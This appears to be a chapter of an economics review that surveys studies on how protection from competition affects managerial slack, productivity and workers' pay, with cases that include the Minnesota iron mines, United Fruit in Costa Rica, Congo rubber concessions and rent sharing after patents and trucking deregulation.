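Managers who are protected from takeovers may still face pressure from competitors. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) used a sample of 10,960 firms to test whether the same thirty laws had the same effect in industries with many competitors.

They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. Ten firms with a tenth of the market each give 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. Two equal firms give 0.5, and a monopoly gives 1. Their estimates imply roughly this relationship, where H is the index:

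change in return on assets after a law = 0.1 − 3.3 × H percentage points

In the most competitive fifth of the sample, H averaged 0.067, so the return fell by only 0.1 points. In the least competitive fifth, H averaged 0.479 and the return fell by 1.5 points, a big loss against an average return of 7.4%. Because the formula allows only a straight-line relationship between H and the effect, Giroud and Mueller also split the sample into thirds. Returns did not change significantly in the most competitive third, but fell by 0.8 points in the middle third and 1.2 points in the least competitive.

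Taken at face value, this means that protection from raiders does little harm where rivals still keep costs down.

The money went on much the same things as in the plant records. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies all rose relative to the size of the business in industries with little competition, but not in highly competitive ones. Capital spending, growth in assets and purchases of other companies did not change in either group. Giroud and Mueller suggest that protected managers were avoiding arguments with suppliers, unions and departments that wanted bigger budgets. They warn that few companies report their wage spending, and that the figures are noisy.

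The fall in profits seems to reflect worse performance, not just managers ceasing to inflate reported profits to keep raiders away. If only the accounting had changed, profits could have dropped at once. But returns showed no significant fall when a law came less than six months before the end of a company's financial year, presumably because most of that year's business was already done. The usual accounting signs of manipulation did not change either.

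Giroud and Mueller found the first newspaper reports for 19 of the laws and measured how the affected shares moved over two days, compared with what the wider market would predict. The shares fell by 0.32% on average. The fall was 0.54% in the less competitive half of industries and too small to distinguish from zero in the more competitive half. The difference between the two halves wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between the most and least competitive quarters was. These results suggest that investors expected managers to slacken, but don't prove it. Investors may just have been disappointed that nobody would now offer them a high price for their shares.

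The laws significantly reduced takeovers only in the most competitive third of industries, where managers did not become slack. In the other two thirds, where returns fell, takeovers did not become significantly rarer. Giroud and Mueller's explanation is that slack makes a company a more rewarding target, which offset the extra difficulty of buying it. That is possible, but the evidence would be more convincing if takeovers had clearly fallen where managers relaxed.

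### How much protection the laws really added

Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that researchers cannot determine the effect of one of these laws without knowing what else protected the firm at the time. Their earlier draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (2015), shows the problems most clearly.

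From 1976 until 1982, an older type of takeover law gave managers of Massachusetts firms some of the strongest protection they ever had. Thirty-eight states had such laws before the Supreme Court effectively ended them in *Edgar v. MITE*. A simple study that dates protection from Massachusetts's 1989 business combination law therefore wrongly counts about half of the years from 1976 to 1989 as unprotected.

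This objection is serious, but it probably doesn't account for all of the results. Bertrand and Mullainathan repeated their main tests using only data from 1987 to 1995, well after the old laws had gone. Production workers' pay still rose by 0.7%, about half the original estimate but statistically significant, and productivity still fell by 1.3 percentiles.

Another problem is the poison pill, a plan that gives every shareholder except the raider new rights to stock, which shrinks the raider's stake and makes the takeover too expensive. A board can adopt one after a raider appears, so even a company without a pill has a "shadow pill". Delaware's highest court approved the device in 1985. About half of the companies on American stock exchanges have Delaware charters, and the state's 1988 antitakeover law may have added little to the protection they already had.

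Some companies also asked for the laws. In July 1987 Mesa Petroleum announced that it would buy a stake in Boeing, and within two weeks Washington State passed a business combination law in a special session. The law was hardly an outside event for Boeing, though it may have been for other companies incorporated there.

Karpoff and Wittry then reran the standard tests on seven outcomes, with controls for other laws, court rulings and the firms that had lobbied. For four of the seven, including return on assets, the business combination laws no longer had a significant effect of their own. But returns were lower under laws that authorised poison pills, under laws that took away a raider's votes unless the other shareholders restored them, and under business combination laws after a federal appeals court upheld one in 1989. So protection was still linked to lower profit, though researchers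 had attributed the link to the wrong law. Wages were not among the seven outcomes, so the finding of better pay has not been tested this way.

Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, is more sceptical and objects to the usual statistical method. States passed their laws in different years, and this method sometimes compares firms that are just getting a law with firms that already have one. Suppose a law raises pay by 1% a year for several years, and New York's firms get theirs in 1985 and Delaware's in 1988. When pay starts to rise in Delaware, it is still rising in New York, so comparing the two could show no effect. In other cases, such a comparison can show an effect where there is none. Using methods designed to avoid this problem, Baker finds little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect on firms.

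Baker argues that the shadow pill had already protected managers from takeovers. If so, the laws were a poor experiment because they barely changed the pressure on managers. It would not follow that safe managers behave just like threatened ones. The takeover laws are therefore modest evidence for slack and weaker evidence for higher pay. A better test needs an unmistakable change in pressure.

### Iron mines that suddenly had a rival

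The iron mines of Minnesota and their neighbours supplied the steelworks around the Great Lakes for nearly a century without foreign competition. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, shows that distance protected them. Iron ore is heavy and cheap, sometimes as little as $10 a ton at the mine, so shipping can cost more than the ore itself. Brazil was the only serious threat, and its producers could already sell to Europe. They would send ore to Chicago only if the price there was above

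price in Europe + (shipping cost to Chicago − shipping cost to Europe)

In 1994, Brazilian ore pellets sold for $38.03 a ton in Europe, including $6.50 for shipping. Shipping them to Chicago cost $24.35 a ton, so the local mines could charge up to $55.88 there, 47% more than the European price, before a Brazilian producer would earn more by selling in Chicago instead of Europe.

Competition among the local mines didn't bring costs down, because a new mine had to open where the ore was and deal with the same union and towns. When Inland Steel opened one in the late 1970s, it had essentially the same union contract and paid the same taxes as the other mines.

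Steel production then collapsed on both sides of the Atlantic. The price that Brazilian producers received for ore bound for Europe fell by more than a quarter between 1982 and 1984, which lowered the price at which they would find it worth selling in Chicago by the same amount. Brazilian pellets would have cost over 20% more than local ones in Chicago in the late 1970s, but over 20% less by the early 1980s. Minnesota's output had already halved between 1980 and 1982, and every mine in the state closed for a time while its owners considered shutting it for good.

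The mines responded by becoming far more productive. Output per hour in Minnesota showed little trend in the 1970s, then more than doubled from 1980 to 1987. It also roughly doubled in the American industry as a whole and in Canada. Canadian mines got up to 60% more ore from the same amount of fuel, power and supplies, so they weren't just replacing workers with other inputs.

The usual explanations account for very little of this:

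- **Closing the worst mines** never explained more than 7% of Minnesota's gain.
- **New equipment** can't have mattered much, because investment was at record lows relative to output. The American steel industry adopted far more new technology in the same years, and its output per hour rose by 63%, compared with 103% in iron ore.
- **A more skilled workforce** would show up in Canadian statistics that adjust hours for age and education. Those adjusted hours fell by 43% in the 1980s and ordinary hours by 46%, which leaves little room for skill.

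### What changed in the mines

Schmitz traces most of the gain to work rules. Before the crisis, machine operators could not change their machines' fuses, tighten the bolts or help the repair crew. Repair workers belonged to as many as 30 job categories, and each could do only the tasks in their own. If a job needed a welder and a pipefitter, one often waited for the other. Repair staff made up about half the workforce at several mines.

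These rules required extra people and also kept machines idle. The furnaces that bake ore into pellets run at about 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody turns them off for a short repair, so they burned fuel during repairs while producing nothing. Even a change of shift could stop a truck for 15 to 30 minutes while a van fetched the new driver, which is 3 to 6% of an eight-hour shift.

During the crisis, miners gave up some of these practices voluntarily, and new contracts removed others. Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, estimated that it needed two fewer repair workers for every five machine operators allowed to look after their own machines. Repair work there fell from more than half of all hours to about 28%, and this accounted for over three quarters of the lost jobs. Output returned to its old level with half the staff.

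Fuel records can be used to check whether machines were spending less time waiting. If they were, the mines should have saved fuel on equipment that keeps running during a stoppage, such as furnaces and diesel trucks, but not electricity on machines that workers could switch off. Between 1982 and 1987, American ore output rose by 45%. Furnace fuel use rose by only about 3% and vehicle fuel use fell by more than 15%, while electricity use rose slightly faster than output.

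Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez (2002), in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, compared iron ore producers around the world. Steel production fell by about a third in the Atlantic region but very little in the Pacific, and high shipping costs kept the two markets fairly separate. Most Atlantic producers doubled their output per hour, while Pacific producers gained little. A new mining technique available to everyone would not explain this difference, because it would have helped both groups.

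*Competition and productivity* (Holmes and Schmitz, 2010) reviews evidence of the same pattern, in less dramatic form, in other industries. In American car factories, for example, restrictive rules lasted longest in plants that made large cars and trucks, which faced less competition from imports.

New owners can also end such rules, even without new competition. In 1986 new owners took over the management of Robe River, an Australian iron mine, at a time when the industry was not in crisis. They abolished the restrictive practices almost overnight, despite resistance from union leaders and the regional government. Within five years production rose by about 75% and output per hour tripled. This fits the old argument that a badly run monopoly attracts a buyer who will run it better. But no other Australian mine followed for many years, so owners rarely used this remedy even though it was available.

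### Who paid for the gain

Many people had benefited from the old practices, though calling them "slack" suggests otherwise. The towns taxed each ton of ore, taking about 10% of its value, and the United Steelworkers union won its members good pay and secure jobs. The owners and local managers probably did well too.

When the rent shrank, the towns cut their tax and the miners lost pay, benefits and, in many cases, their jobs. Greenwood and Weiss (2013) found in *Mining Surplus* that in Canada the price of ore fell by about half and hours of work fell by 45%, but output ended up only 8% lower. Real wages fell by 7%, leaving them 25% below their earlier growth trend. The miners who remained worked harder for less pay, while steelmakers got cheaper ore. The largest American steel companies owned most of the mines, so their savings on ore offset some of their losses from selling it.

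Greenwood and Weiss argue that the surplus staff and the easy pace were part of the workers' share of the rent. In their model, a union cares about how many members it has and how well off each one is, and members value both pay and rest. The firm and the union settle pay, staffing and effort together, choosing the combination that makes this product as large as possible:

(firm's profit)^(1 − θ) × (union's welfare)^θ

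Here θ is the union's bargaining power, put at 0.53 for the Canadian mines. A large rent lets the union secure higher wages, more jobs and less effort. When foreign competition shrinks the rent, the union has to give up some of each, and output per hour rises without any new technology.

The model reproduces the rise in productivity almost exactly, but it predicts that wages fell 38% relative to their trend, when they actually fell 25%. The close fit elsewhere shows that the explanation is internally consistent, but it isn't very strong evidence, because Greenwood and Weiss chose ten of the model's numbers to match ten facts about the industry.

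Schmitz had already called this kind of explanation "vastly incomplete". Workers might well want an easier day, but they gain nothing when a furnace sits idle, burning fuel, until a pipefitter arrives. Suppose a rule costs the mine $100 a day and is worth $40 to the miners. The company could pay them $70 to drop it, and each side would be $30 better off.

A likely reason this didn't happen is that neither side could trust the deal to last. The company might stop paying once the rule was gone, or the towns might tax the savings away. Such fears were reasonable, since investors had refused to build Minnesota's pellet plants until the state changed its constitution to limit taxes on them, and steel companies later tried to escape pension promises they had made to people who retired early in the 1980s. So the extra jobs may have been the workers' share of the rent, while the idle machines were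 simply a loss that the company could afford because of the rent.

The iron mines are much stronger evidence for slack than the takeover laws, because the pressure was obvious and the response was large. They also make it harder to believe that protected managers treat workers well out of generosity. The miners did well because the mines could not run without them, and their position weakened once closing the mines became a real possibility. One Minnesota mine, Reserve, shut in the crisis and reopened in 1990 without a union. Within a few years its output per hour was four times its 1980 level, while output per hour at the other surviving mines had at most tripled. Robe River's managers faced no new foreign rival, but they ended the old practices as soon as they found they could override the union.

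Firms seem to become slack when they are safe from rivals, and workers often get some of the benefit through higher pay, more jobs or easier work. But every firm in these studies still needed workers, and the managers who gave them more to avoid conflict did so because those workers could cause trouble.

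## Concession companies and the difference worker mobility made

The iron miners around the Great Lakes did well because the mines needed them and they had a strong union. Plantation companies in the tropics needed labour too, but few of their workers had a union that could win much, and some could not quit. Many of these firms were concession companies, meaning that a government had granted them land and usually the sole right to exploit it. Such a company had no competitors on its land and was often the only employer there.

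In Costa Rica, households on former banana company land were still better off than their neighbours in 2011, 27 years after the company stopped growing bananas there. In the north of the Congo, by contrast, people from former rubber concessions have less education, less wealth and worse health than people from just outside them.

### Comparing the two sides of a border

Companies chose their land, so comparing it with the rest of the country would be misleading. But a stretch of boundary can provide a natural experiment if somebody drew it for reasons unrelated to the land's prospects. Villages a few kilometres apart on either side have much the same soil, weather and national government, but only those on one side belonged to the company. Researchers then use census or survey records to see whether living conditions change abruptly at the line, even decades later. In simplified form, they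 estimate

poverty = γ × inside + f(latitude, longitude) + other characteristics

Here "inside" is 1 for a household on company land and 0 for one outside it. The function f accounts for gradual changes in poverty across the map, as there might be towards a town. The coefficient γ measures the sudden change in poverty at the boundary, after accounting for those gradual changes.

The method fails if the line follows something that itself affects outcomes, such as a ridge, or if more capable people moved to one side. It also makes a company look better than it was if the company made its neighbours poorer. Because γ measures only the difference between the two sides, it misses any effect the company had on both equally.

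### United Fruit's land in Costa Rica

The American-owned United Fruit Company operated in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984, on a concession that covered almost 9% of the country. It was the only employer on this land and required its workers to live there. *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020) used the border method to measure the company's effect on living standards.

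Most of the concession's boundary can't be used for this comparison, because the company had picked the flat land. The exception is a stretch redrawn in 1904, when the legislature settled a dispute over the original contract. The new line was supposed to follow the Reventazón River, but splitting up existing plots would have been expensive, so the government left them whole and the line strayed to either side of the river. The government also barred the company and all other foreigners from buying the land it had recovered, which kept the line fixed. Within 5 km of the line, company land averaged 38.6 metres above sea level and the land outside averaged 38.2. Hardly anyone had lived there before the company came; the 1864 census counted 545 people on the entire Caribbean coast.

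In the study, a household is poor if it lacks any of four things: adequate housing, sanitation, schooling for its children, or enough earners to support its members. In 1973, while the company was still operating, households inside the concession were 29% less likely to be poor than those outside. The gap averaged 12.4 percentage points over four censuses from 1973 to 2011, in an area where 48.1% of households were poor. Only 56% of the gap had closed by 2011.

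This measure may favour the company, which provided houses and schools directly. But satellite images also show 21% more light at night on its former land, which suggests that output there was about 6% higher.

The river doesn't seem to explain the gap. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten found similar results among the 1,937 households on the "wrong" side of it (company households to the north and other households to the south). In Méndez and Van Patten (2022), *Supplement to "Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development"*, they also moved the boundary 2 or 4 km in either direction, so that both groups lived on the same side of the real one. The gap in poverty was then never more than 1.9 points and never statistically significant.

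The company also didn't attract unusually capable people. In the 1927 census, migrants to its areas were 10.3 percentage points less likely to own property than migrants to other parts of Costa Rica, and 4.7 points less likely to be literate. The neighbouring land doesn't look damaged either. In 1973 it was less poor than other rural areas nearby, although that comparison covers only seven census blocks.

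### Why the company built schools

By 1955 United Fruit had built 62 primary schools on its land in Costa Rica. Between 1947 and 1963 it spent on average 23% more per pupil than the government did. It also ran hospitals, for which it deducted 2% of workers' pay, and gave most workers free housing. A plantation clearly benefits from healthy workers, but its reason for paying to educate their children is less clear.

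According to the company's own reports, the reason was that workers kept leaving. Many banana workers left for the high wages that coffee growers offered at harvest time. In the medical department's report for 1923, a superintendent estimated that labourers in one division stayed less than two months on average. To keep workers, the 1925 report recommended comfortable camps, and gardens, schools and entertainment for the families of married men. "We must take an interest in our people," it said. Spending rose in the mid-1920s, and in 1929 a farm superintendent wrote that the old labour shortages had stopped recurring.

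These reports may overstate how much turnover mattered to the people who approved the spending, because a medical department has its own reasons to argue for a bigger welfare budget. But they don't suggest that kindness was the main motive. One advantage of settled communities, according to the 1922 report, was that their inhabitants "can be kept under more strict control".

Workers exerted pressure mainly by quitting, and unions seem to have played a small part. The Communist Party helped win higher minimum wages for banana and coffee workers before 1943. But a banana workers' union formed in 1949 had only 104 members by 1952. A strike in 1953 collapsed, and another in 1955 won minor concessions, mostly on housing.

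If so, the company should have done more for workers who had better alternatives. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten tested this by measuring how close each company district was to land suited to coffee. Households in districts that scored one percentage point higher on this measure were 2.8 points less likely to be poor in 2000 and 2011. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten call the calculation "heroic" and treat it as suggestive, which seems right because coffee regions could have enriched nearby districts after 1984 in ways unrelated to United Fruit.

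Restrictions kept Black Costa Ricans from moving from the Caribbean coast to the Pacific coast, so they had fewer places to go. In the supplement's data for 2000 and 2011, households without a Black member on former company land had 0.21 fewer unmet needs than their neighbours outside, but for households with a Black member the advantage was only 0.04. This fits the idea that the company did less for people who found it harder to leave, though discrimination in later decades could also have produced the pattern.

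United Fruit might instead have tried to stop its workers from leaving. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten think Costa Rican politics prevented this. Many of the elite grew coffee and needed workers who could move at harvest time, and some political groups wanted the banana workers' support. In Colombia, armed forces stopped United Fruit's workers from forming unions and from leaving the plantations around Santa Marta and Ciénaga, which are now among the poorest cities in the country. The Colombian case suggests that the company's conduct depended on what the government allowed, but it is much weaker evidence because nobody has compared the two sides of a border there.

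### What the model predicts if workers move less

The border comparison can't show what United Fruit did to Costa Rica as a whole, or what it would have done if its workers had been less mobile. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten built a model to estimate both. In the model, people compare the wages, prices and amenities of each place, such as its schools and hospitals. They also consider the cost of moving and their personal tastes. The share of people from place i who choose place j is

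(Wⱼ / λᵢⱼ)^θ / Σₙ (Wₙ / λᵢₙ)^θ

W is how good life is in a place, λ is the cost of moving there, and θ is how strongly people respond to differences between places. The company chooses wages and amenities, knowing that a worse package will drive more workers away.

Suppose there are only two places, one of them the company's land. Moving is free and life is equally good in both, so half the people live in each. The company then makes life on its land 10% worse. If θ is 5.11, the estimate for Costa Rica, the company's share of the population falls from 50% to 37%, and it loses about a quarter of its workers. If θ is half that, its share falls only to 43%, and it loses about an eighth. If θ is zero, nobody leaves, however bad the conditions.

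The table shows the company's estimated effect, compared with a Costa Rica in which its region had been like the rest of the country. The second column shows the estimates for a hypothetical case in which the company had to compete for workers within its own region. Welfare here means the change in consumption that would make people equally well off.

| | Only employer | Competing for workers |
|---|---|---|
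| Amenities in the company's region | up 38.1% | up 11.2% |
| Wages in the company's region | down 7.8% | up 14.9% |
| Welfare in the company's region | up 24.2% | up 21.8% |
| Welfare in the whole country | up 2.9% | up 2.2% |

In the model, a sole employer holds wages down, as monopsony theory predicts, but spends much more on amenities. Workers are slightly better off than they would be under competition, but only because the model assumes that schools and hospitals make them more productive. Without that assumption, they would be better off under competition.

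In the model, United Fruit's benefit to the country depends on how easily workers can leave. If people had been half as mobile, the company would have lowered the country's welfare by 6% instead of raising it by 2.9%. The benefit also depends on the state having been poor. If the government had collected 19% of national income in tax instead of 13%, it could have provided more amenities itself, and the company's presence would have lowered welfare by 1.9%.

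These predictions are about hypothetical countries. The model reproduces the gap at the border fairly well, but this is weak support, because Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten used that gap to set one of its parameters.

The figures also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier draft, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020) put the difference in poverty at 26%, with 63% of the gap closing. In the abstract of *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2021) still stated that the company's effect on welfare rises with worker mobility. In the abstract of the *Econometrica* version, published under the same title, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) make the narrower claim that the company's investment rises with mobility, and they don't include the 29%, the 2.9% or the 6%.

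The published supplement also gives results for every stretch of the boundary where the land is similar on both sides. The poverty gap there was 10.2 points in 1973, or about 14% of that year's poverty rate, half the working paper's headline figure. By 2011 it had barely narrowed, to 9.5 points. The finding that company land was less poor holds up well, but the size of the gap depends on which stretch of the boundary is measured. The welfare figures are best read as an illustration of how much mobility could matter.

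### Rubber in the Congo

The Congo Free State was the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908. Demand for rubber soared after the invention of the pneumatic tyre, and in 1892 Leopold gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect it across large areas of the north. Their European agents earned more if they delivered more rubber. The companies had militias, the support of the colony's army and official permission to use force. Village chiefs had to enforce collection quotas, and those who refused were killed and replaced by outsiders who would cooperate.

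This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's prediction that employers use more force when labour becomes more valuable and workers have nowhere better to go.

In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, Lowes and Montero (2021) applied the border method to these concessions. Officials had used river basins to define the boundaries when they knew little about the interior, and the lines don't match today's political or ethnic borders. The concessions lasted only 14 years. In health surveys from 2007 and 2014, a century after they ended, people inside the old boundaries had significantly worse education, wealth and health than people just outside them. Lowes and Montero found no evidence that migration, the use of river basins as borders, or later colonial and missionary spending explained the difference.

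Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the edge of the old Anversoise concession, to find out how the damage lasted so long. The town did not exist in the rubber years, so its people are migrants or their descendants. They compared people whose ancestors came from villages inside the concessions with those whose ancestors came from outside. Chiefs in the villages inside were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected and more likely to have inherited their position. These chiefs also did less to maintain roads and schools or to settle disputes.

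People with roots in the concessions were more trusting, felt closer to others and were more willing to share money, in survey answers and in an experimental task. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers learned to rely on each other because they couldn't rely on their chiefs. Relying on each other might also help bad chiefs stay in power, since it gives villagers less reason to hold a chief to account.

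That is a plausible reading of the survey, but the survey doesn't prove that poor government caused the trust. The study has better evidence that the lasting economic harm came from the villages themselves, because the children of migrants from the two areas do about equally well in Gemena, even though their attitudes still differ.

### Sugar in Java

The Dutch Cultivation System in nineteenth-century Java also relied on forced labour, but it led to more lasting development. The colonial government made villages grow sugar cane for nearby factories. Dell and Olken (2017), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared villages just inside each factory's catchment area with villages just outside. The villages forced to grow cane had more schools and substantially more education, both at the time and today. They also had more village-owned land. Places near the old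 factories are more industrialised now.

The study compares places, so it doesn't show that forced labour benefited the people who did it. A farmer who had to grow cane may have gained nothing from a school that his grandchildren attended. Villages outside the catchment area were also under colonial rule, so the comparison can't show what Java might have been like without colonial rule.

The Javanese villages complicate the contrast between Costa Rica and the Congo, because the villagers had no free choice either. One likely explanation is the difference between the crops. Sugar production needs factories, which can support other businesses long after the forced labour ends. Wild rubber needed almost no equipment or training, and the companies could ship it out by river, so they had little reason to build anything.

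### Company towns in the coalfields

American coal companies in the early twentieth century often owned the miners' houses and the local store. In popular memory, these stores kept miners permanently in debt. WVU Libraries' *Economic Control*, an exhibit on West Virginia's mines, supports much of that picture. Miners had to buy their own tools at the company store and could owe the company money before their first day of work. They earned about 40 cents per ton of coal, and some operators rigged the scales so that two tons counted as one and a half. A miner who lost his job also lost his family's home.

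The economist Price Fishback gives a milder account in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?* (1986). In areas without unions, prices at company stores were generally similar to those at independent stores nearby, and most miners were not in debt to the store. Fishback argues that this was because miners could move. A company that charged too much for food had to pay higher wages or lose workers to another mine. *The Company Town*, an encyclopedia article, reports that food cost 4.2% more at company stores in one comparison and 7% more in another, in Alabama. A miner who spent half their pay on food would need about 2% more pay to offset the 4.2% difference.

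At isolated mines, where the store had no competitor, higher wages may have made up for higher prices. Conditions also varied with the demand for labour, since miners gain little by threatening to leave in a slump, when no other mine is hiring.

Both accounts can be right. Miners could easily compare the price of flour in two towns, but a false scale is much harder to detect. Competition for workers would then do more to hold down store prices than to stop cheating at the scales. Company housing also made dismissal frightening, even for miners who could easily move to another mine that offered a house, so they might still have been afraid to argue with a bad employer.

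### Mobility, force and the needs of the business

All these businesses had a secure hold on their land or their town, so security alone can't explain why their effects differed so much.

| Case | Could workers leave? | Use of force | What the business needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Fruit, Costa Rica | Yes, often to coffee farms | Little | Settled workers, railways | Less poverty than next door |
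| Rubber companies, Congo | Hardly | Extreme | Almost no investment | Worse education, wealth and health |
| Sugar system, Java | No free choice of crop | Compulsory cultivation | Factories | More schools and education |
| Coal towns, United States | Usually, to other mines | Threat of eviction | Houses near the mine | Store prices close to competitors' |

In Costa Rica and the coalfields, employers had to offer tolerable conditions because workers could go elsewhere. The rubber companies could force people to work by threatening them, so they didn't have to offer anything. How easily workers could leave best explains how these firms treated them at the time, but it explains less about how prosperous the places later became. Evidence from Java suggests that later prosperity also depends on whether the business had to build something that other people could use after it had gone.

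Governments had a lot of influence over both workers' mobility and the use of force. Leopold's army backed the rubber agents, and Colombian forces kept United Fruit's workers on the plantations. The coffee growers who protected labour mobility in Costa Rica had their own interest in doing so. A firm may therefore treat its workers better because some other powerful group also needs them.

Four cases are too few to separate these causes. The Congo had immobile workers, extreme violence and a crop that needed no investment, and any of these might account for some of the harm. Three of the four cases also involve colonies or foreign companies in poor countries, where governments provided few services to compare with a firm's.

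Later surveys also cover only survivors and their descendants. An estimated 10 million people, about half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920, and many of them lived outside these two concessions. None of the dead appear in a survey from 2007, so the border comparison leaves out the worst of what happened. It also understates the concessions' effect if violence spread to neighboring villages.

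Finally, all of these companies needed large numbers of workers. United Fruit came closest to not needing them in 1984, when it gave up growing bananas in Costa Rica to concentrate on marketing. It left its plantations there, and local people kept some of the benefit of what it had built when it needed their work. This doesn't show how it would have treated them if it had kept the land but no longer needed them.

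## Wage records of workers in protected firms

United Fruit spent money on houses and schools to keep its workers. Tax and payroll records show more directly how much of a protected firm's rent usually goes to its workers. In the best-studied cases, protected firms shared their rents, though very unevenly, and large firms seem to share less now than they did in the 1980s.

### Following extra profit into pay packets

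Williams (2015), in *Firm-level determinants of wages and productivity*, recounts how a university department lost a secretary after a few months to IBM, which paid secretaries much more than other local employers did. IBM may have been sharing its rent, but it may also have hired better secretaries or expected more of them.

Economists tell these apart by finding an event that raises a firm's profit for reasons unrelated to its workers, then tracking the workers' pay. In a perfectly competitive labour market, pay shouldn't move, because the firm can already hire all the staff it wants at the going wage. If pay rises with profit, the firm is sharing rent.

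Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2018), in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, reviewed studies that matched workers to their employers. Wages typically rose by 0.5 to 1.5% when value added per worker (sales minus bought-in materials and services) rose by 10%. At a firm with value added of $100,000 per worker and wages of $60,000, a $10,000 rise in value added per worker would typically come with a raise of $300 to $900 for each worker.

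Many of these estimates rely on ordinary changes in a firm's figures, which may be temporary. A firm has less reason to raise pay after one good year than after gaining a long-lasting monopoly.

### Who gained when a firm won a patent

A patent is a legal monopoly over an invention, so it comes closer to a secure rent. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, linked American patent applications from about 2001–2011 to the tax records of the firms and their employees. They compared firms whose first application the patent office initially allowed with those whose first application it initially rejected. The firms had applied in the same year and field of technology, and their pay and profits had followed similar paths before the decision.

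Most patents are worth little, so Kline and colleagues predicted each patent's value from facts known when the firm applied, using the stock market's reactions to other companies' patents. Patents outside the top fifth by predicted value had no detectable effect on pay or profits. A patent in the top fifth raised the firm's surplus (wages plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee per year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, so workers got roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus.

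The average hides large differences between workers:

| Group | Change in average yearly earnings |
|---|---|
| Employees who had been there since the application | up $7,800 |
| New hires | no detectable change |
| Inventors | up $16,900 |
| Everyone except inventors | up $2,200 |
| Men | up $5,900 |
| Women | no detectable change |
| Best-paid quarter of the firm | up $8,100 |
| Other three quarters | no detectable change |

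Employees who had been at the firm since the application gained about 61 cents for every extra dollar of surplus per employee, or 48 cents excluding inventors. Their share of the total was less than 61%, because the firm also employed other people. The pay of company officers, mostly senior managers, rose enough to account for the whole rise in average pay.

Kline and colleagues conclude that firms share rents with the employees who are most expensive to replace. The groups whose pay rose most also became more likely to stay. Employees who left did not keep the gain in their next jobs, so their pay probably hadn't risen just because the patent revealed their talent. In the model fitted to these results, replacing an established employee costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year, and established employees receive about 73% of that cost as extra pay.

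If managers had raised pay out of generosity, they would have had little reason to leave out newcomers and lower-paid workers. The results fit the bargaining formula better, because it ties a worker's share to what the firm would lose if that worker left. But these firms were small, with a median of 17 employees when they applied, and very different from a railway or a large online platform. A big protected firm with a standardised workforce might share much less of its rents with workers.

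### What drivers lost when trucking opened up

If regulation gives a firm a rent and workers receive part of it, their pay should fall when deregulation lets in new competitors.

Regulation restricted competition in American trucking until around 1980. In *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, Rose (1987) found that unionised drivers earned 50% more than non-union drivers before deregulation and less than 30% more afterwards. Rose estimated the total loss to union drivers at between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year.

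The decline of unions throughout the economy at the time is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the union premium in trucking. That premium shrank by more than 40% within a few years, while the average union premium in American private industry took almost four decades to shrink by about 29%.

Non-union drivers seem to have received no significant part of the rent, though they did similar work. Owners did receive some, since Rose showed in *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (1985) that announcements of deregulation reduced trucking firms' expected profits by an amount equal to 8 to 19% of the firms' total value.

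Drivers' pay depended on more than regulation and unions. *What Are Over-the-Road Truckers Paid For?* (2012) distinguishes firms that combine many small shipments from firms that carry full loads for one customer. The two types organise their drivers' work differently. Some of the paper's results contradict Rose's predictions, so part of the apparent regulatory rent may have come from how firms organised the work.

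### Whether rents had paid for discrimination

Until the mid-1970s, regulations limited American banks' ability to enter new markets. States lifted these limits over the next 25 years. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after deregulation and women's by 3%.

Suppose a man earned $100 a day and a woman $70 before deregulation. Afterward, he would earn $88 and she would earn about $68. Her pay would go from 70% of his to 77%, although she would earn slightly less than before.

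Becker's theory of discrimination predicts that a firm will discriminate less when it loses its protection from rivals. Black's *Competition and Discrimination* (1999) applies the same reasoning to foreign trade, arguing that competition from imports should raise women's relative pay most in industries where firms had few competitors before.

The banking result doesn't prove prejudice, because men may have held more of the senior jobs, whose occupants are expensive to replace, and so had more rent to lose. Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern at firms that won patents, where the pay of long-standing male employees rose 2.9 times as much as that of their female colleagues. This was only partly because more of the inventors were men. Men who weren't inventors still gained about $4,000, nearly twice the average for all non-inventors.

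*Rent Sharing and Gender Discrimination in Collegiate Athletics* examines the hiring of coaches after the creation of the Bowl Championship Series, which gave some American university sports programmes more market power. As these programmes' market share grew, they employed fewer female coaches relative to male coaches. The paper presents this as clear support for Becker's theory that competition limits discrimination, but college coaching is an unusual labour market, so the result may not apply to ordinary companies.

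Together, the studies make it fairly likely that rents funded some discrimination. They provide stronger evidence that men received most of the rent, whatever the reason.

### Belgian coal owners who acted as one employer

A worker can get a share of some new profit and still earn much less than they produce. Caldwell and colleagues reported a median estimate that, in the simplest monopsony model, implies workers are paid about two thirds of what they add to revenue. The estimate is based on how readily workers quit when pay falls. Researchers can also estimate directly what a worker adds and compare it with the wage.

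In *Colluding Against Workers*, Delabastita and Rubens (2024) compared wages with the value workers added at 227 Belgian coal firms between 1845 and 1913. Government engineers inspected the mines every year and recorded output, prices, staff and spending. Delabastita and Rubens used these records to estimate how much coal an extra worker would produce and what it would sell for. At the median firm, workers received about two thirds of the value they added until the 1870s, about 60% in the 1880s and 1890s, and less than half after 1900.

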